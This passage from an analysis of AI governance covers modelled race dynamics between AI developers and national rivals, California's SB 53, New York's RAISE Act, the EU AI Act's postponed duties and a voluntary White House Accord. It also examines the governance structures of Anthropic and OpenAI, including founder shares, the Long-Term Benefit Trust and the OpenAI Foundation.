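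Agreements are hardest between countries that are nearly equal. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the standard cost of inspection, such countries could never start a pause, though they could if inspection cost half as much. Even where a pause is possible, both countries may race because each expects the other to.

### National limits with a foreign rival

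In Gan's earlier model, a common rule for American developers lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, but a foreign rival also weakens this rule. Under the rule, developers put only 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research, and a foreign follower at full speed would overtake them after about 13.6 months. They need to put in at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead. When the danger from both countries is included, the best constant share is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent risk. Raising safety research to 25 percent of compute and capability research to 5 percent lowers the risk to 41 percent.

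Some limits increase total risk. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent, but if the follower is racing, it raises the total danger from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels.

Spending on security makes a promise to pause easier to keep, besides protecting the models from theft. If the leader halves the rate at which its discoveries leak, it can pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, and the total risk after the longest such pause falls from 29 to 18 percent.

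### State laws that enforce a developer's own words

Several US states have turned voluntary safety policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

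A developer can still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law binds a developer only to the current version of its framework, so the developer can loosen a limit shortly before reaching it. It can also keep its more ambitious goals in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

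The maximum fine of $1 million is small for Anthropic. The Tech Portal puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawsuits, lost customers and public anger would probably cost it far more.

SB 53 makes it harder to break a promise quietly, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks and publicly explain any revisions. Vague wording still leaves room for dispute. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI had called its own framework ambiguous in connection with that release. The law also gives developers some reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to enforce.

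New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own frameworks contained. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

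Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor can tell the public whether a developer follows its framework, while California mostly relies on the developer's own reports and on whistleblowers for this information. But if the developer can rewrite the framework, it can make the audit less demanding. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

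State legislatures can repeal these laws, and Congress can override them with a federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance in 2028 has to consider that the duty may no longer exist by then.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or works inside medical devices. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some uses and August 2027 for others, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, were already in force.

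The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply in time because the technical standards were late. This is a reasonable ground for delay and does not necessarily mean that legislators had become less patient. But Europe's own institutions had set the timetable for those standards, and many companies had lobbied for more time. Keeping the original date would have imposed costs on businesses immediately, while the people the duties protect would have benefited later.

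One postponement can also weaken the next deadline. Suppose a company can spend 100 now to be ready on time. If it waits and the deadline holds, rushing costs it 130. If it waits and legislators postpone the deadline again, preparing later costs it the equivalent of 90 today. Waiting has a lower expected cost only if the company thinks another postponement is more than 75 percent likely. Each delay raises that estimate, and companies that prepared early learn that they spent the money sooner than necessary.

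Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, 3 percent is about $2 billion, two thousand times the maximum for one violation in California. But the fine does little to deter violations while legislators keep postponing the date the duties take effect.

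### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
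- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. It is voluntary, so a company can leave at any time. A company that falsely told investors or customers it was complying might face legal action for deception, but one that left openly would risk only its reputation and its standing with the government.

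The accord also leaves developers free to choose their speed, so in Gan's model the race continues. The accord sets no minimum safety share, and even if audits led every developer to raise its share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive, for instance by identifying methods that don't work. If productivity rose by a quarter and developers kept to their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. In the model, developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent and cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

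These numbers also support the accord. If audits changed safety work enough to cause a fall of 9 or 21 percentage points, that would be a large gain for an agreement that requires no company to slow down. A company can also carry out all four layers without waiting for its rivals, so fear of losing the lead is a weaker excuse for refusing. Auditors who learn how a company records its training runs could later help enforce a speed limit. The accord also mentions that legislators might turn its steps into law.

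Whether the accord helps in the long run depends partly on what governments do next. The White House may treat it as a replacement for legislation, and the public would then go without the penalties a law could provide. A law that codified the four layers without limiting speed would make the audits compulsory, but in Gan's model the race would continue.

Competition law is another difficulty. When rivals meet to set standards, American authorities generally weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A joint decision to slow research would probably attract more suspicion than a joint safety test. Gan therefore distinguishes agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that exempting the first kind from competition law would be harmless.

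### Anthropic's benefit status and trust

In an ordinary company, shareholders who want quick returns can replace directors who delay those returns. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus sets up five classes of common stock to prevent this and offers only one of them to the public.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
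|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% together |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters |

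NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its purpose as a public benefit corporation might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term share value. This warning would make it harder for investors to complain about a pause.

Public benefit corporation status allows a board to put long-term safety ahead of short-term profit but does not require it to. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue the board for balancing profit and the public good poorly. People whom an unsafe model might harm have no such right. A company can also give up the status if its board and a majority of the votes agree, unless its charter sets a stricter requirement.

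Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to represent wider interests. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but they can replace four directors, a majority of the board.

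That majority was incomplete shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an account from 7 October, lists one of the trust's four seats as vacant. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the trustees leave a seat empty, they give up the majority that the structure was designed to provide.

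It is also unclear who can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust explained that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a safeguard against the trustees. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, because the need for commitment would grow too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. After finding no override in the company's charter, loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

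The prospectus appears to have moved that power towards insiders. Mowshowitz, who read it, reported on thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most say may care less than other shareholders about the share price, but they also work for the founders. Outsiders still can't assess the trust properly without reading the full agreement.

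### What the founder share changes

Each founder who stays at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The share decides general shareholder votes, including elections for the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. It expires about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times. That could be decades away, long after Amodei expects transformative AI to arrive.

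UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' votes cannot be diluted and do not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offer price, or roughly 9 percent of the company. The founders therefore control half the votes but bear less than a tenth of any fall in the company's value. If a year's delay cost shareholders $160 billion, as in the earlier estimate, the founders would lose about $15 billion. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so their personal share of that loss would be about $3 billion.

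This makes it easier for them to give up profit for safety, but also for anything else they value, such as the prestige of building the most capable model.

Secure control can lead a founder to give more weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a safety benefit of 100 in five years is worth 28 today to a chief executive with a 20 percent chance of losing the job each year, but 67 if the founder share lowers that chance to 5 percent. This assumes the founder wants the benefit, and job security won't create that desire in someone who doesn't believe in the danger. It also doesn't stop rivals from taking the lead.

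Evidence on founder control at other companies is mixed. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that companies with unequal voting rights tend to be worth more than comparable companies when they list, but lose this advantage within about a decade. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that such rights should expire on a fixed date, because a founder's special insight fades over time while the costs of unchecked control grow. Anthropic's founder share instead ends only after most of the founders have left.

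Shareholders are sometimes more patient than management. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that the company had for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special voting shares, which protected management from these shareholders' calls for more caution.

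Anthropic's trust could act as a check if the founders became careless, but the Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen in a clash. The trust's directors could replace Amodei, and the founders could then ask employees to help overrule the trust. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests that employees would matter a great deal. Its nonprofit board used its full authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

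The founder share removes shareholder pressure, one source of impatience, and gives the decision to seven people. Whether they take more care depends on their judgment and on the competition, which the share structure doesn't change.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to bind its later decisions. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's operating company, a public benefit corporation, and can remove them. The foundation owned about 26 percent of the company at the time of the reorganisation, so it also gains when the company's value rises. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

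The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's reorganisation on condition that it made safety commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general can object if OpenAI breaks these terms, which gives the public stronger protection than Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does.

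The officials still have to find out about a breach, be willing to act, and show that a decision about safety was really about money. The foundation's independence is also limited. When the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation would have to overrule a decision that its own directors had helped to make.

In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' profits, at 100 times the investment for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. In the 2025 reorganisation, with the officials' consent, it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, which ended the promise. The promise would have cost investors money only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and that had not yet happened.
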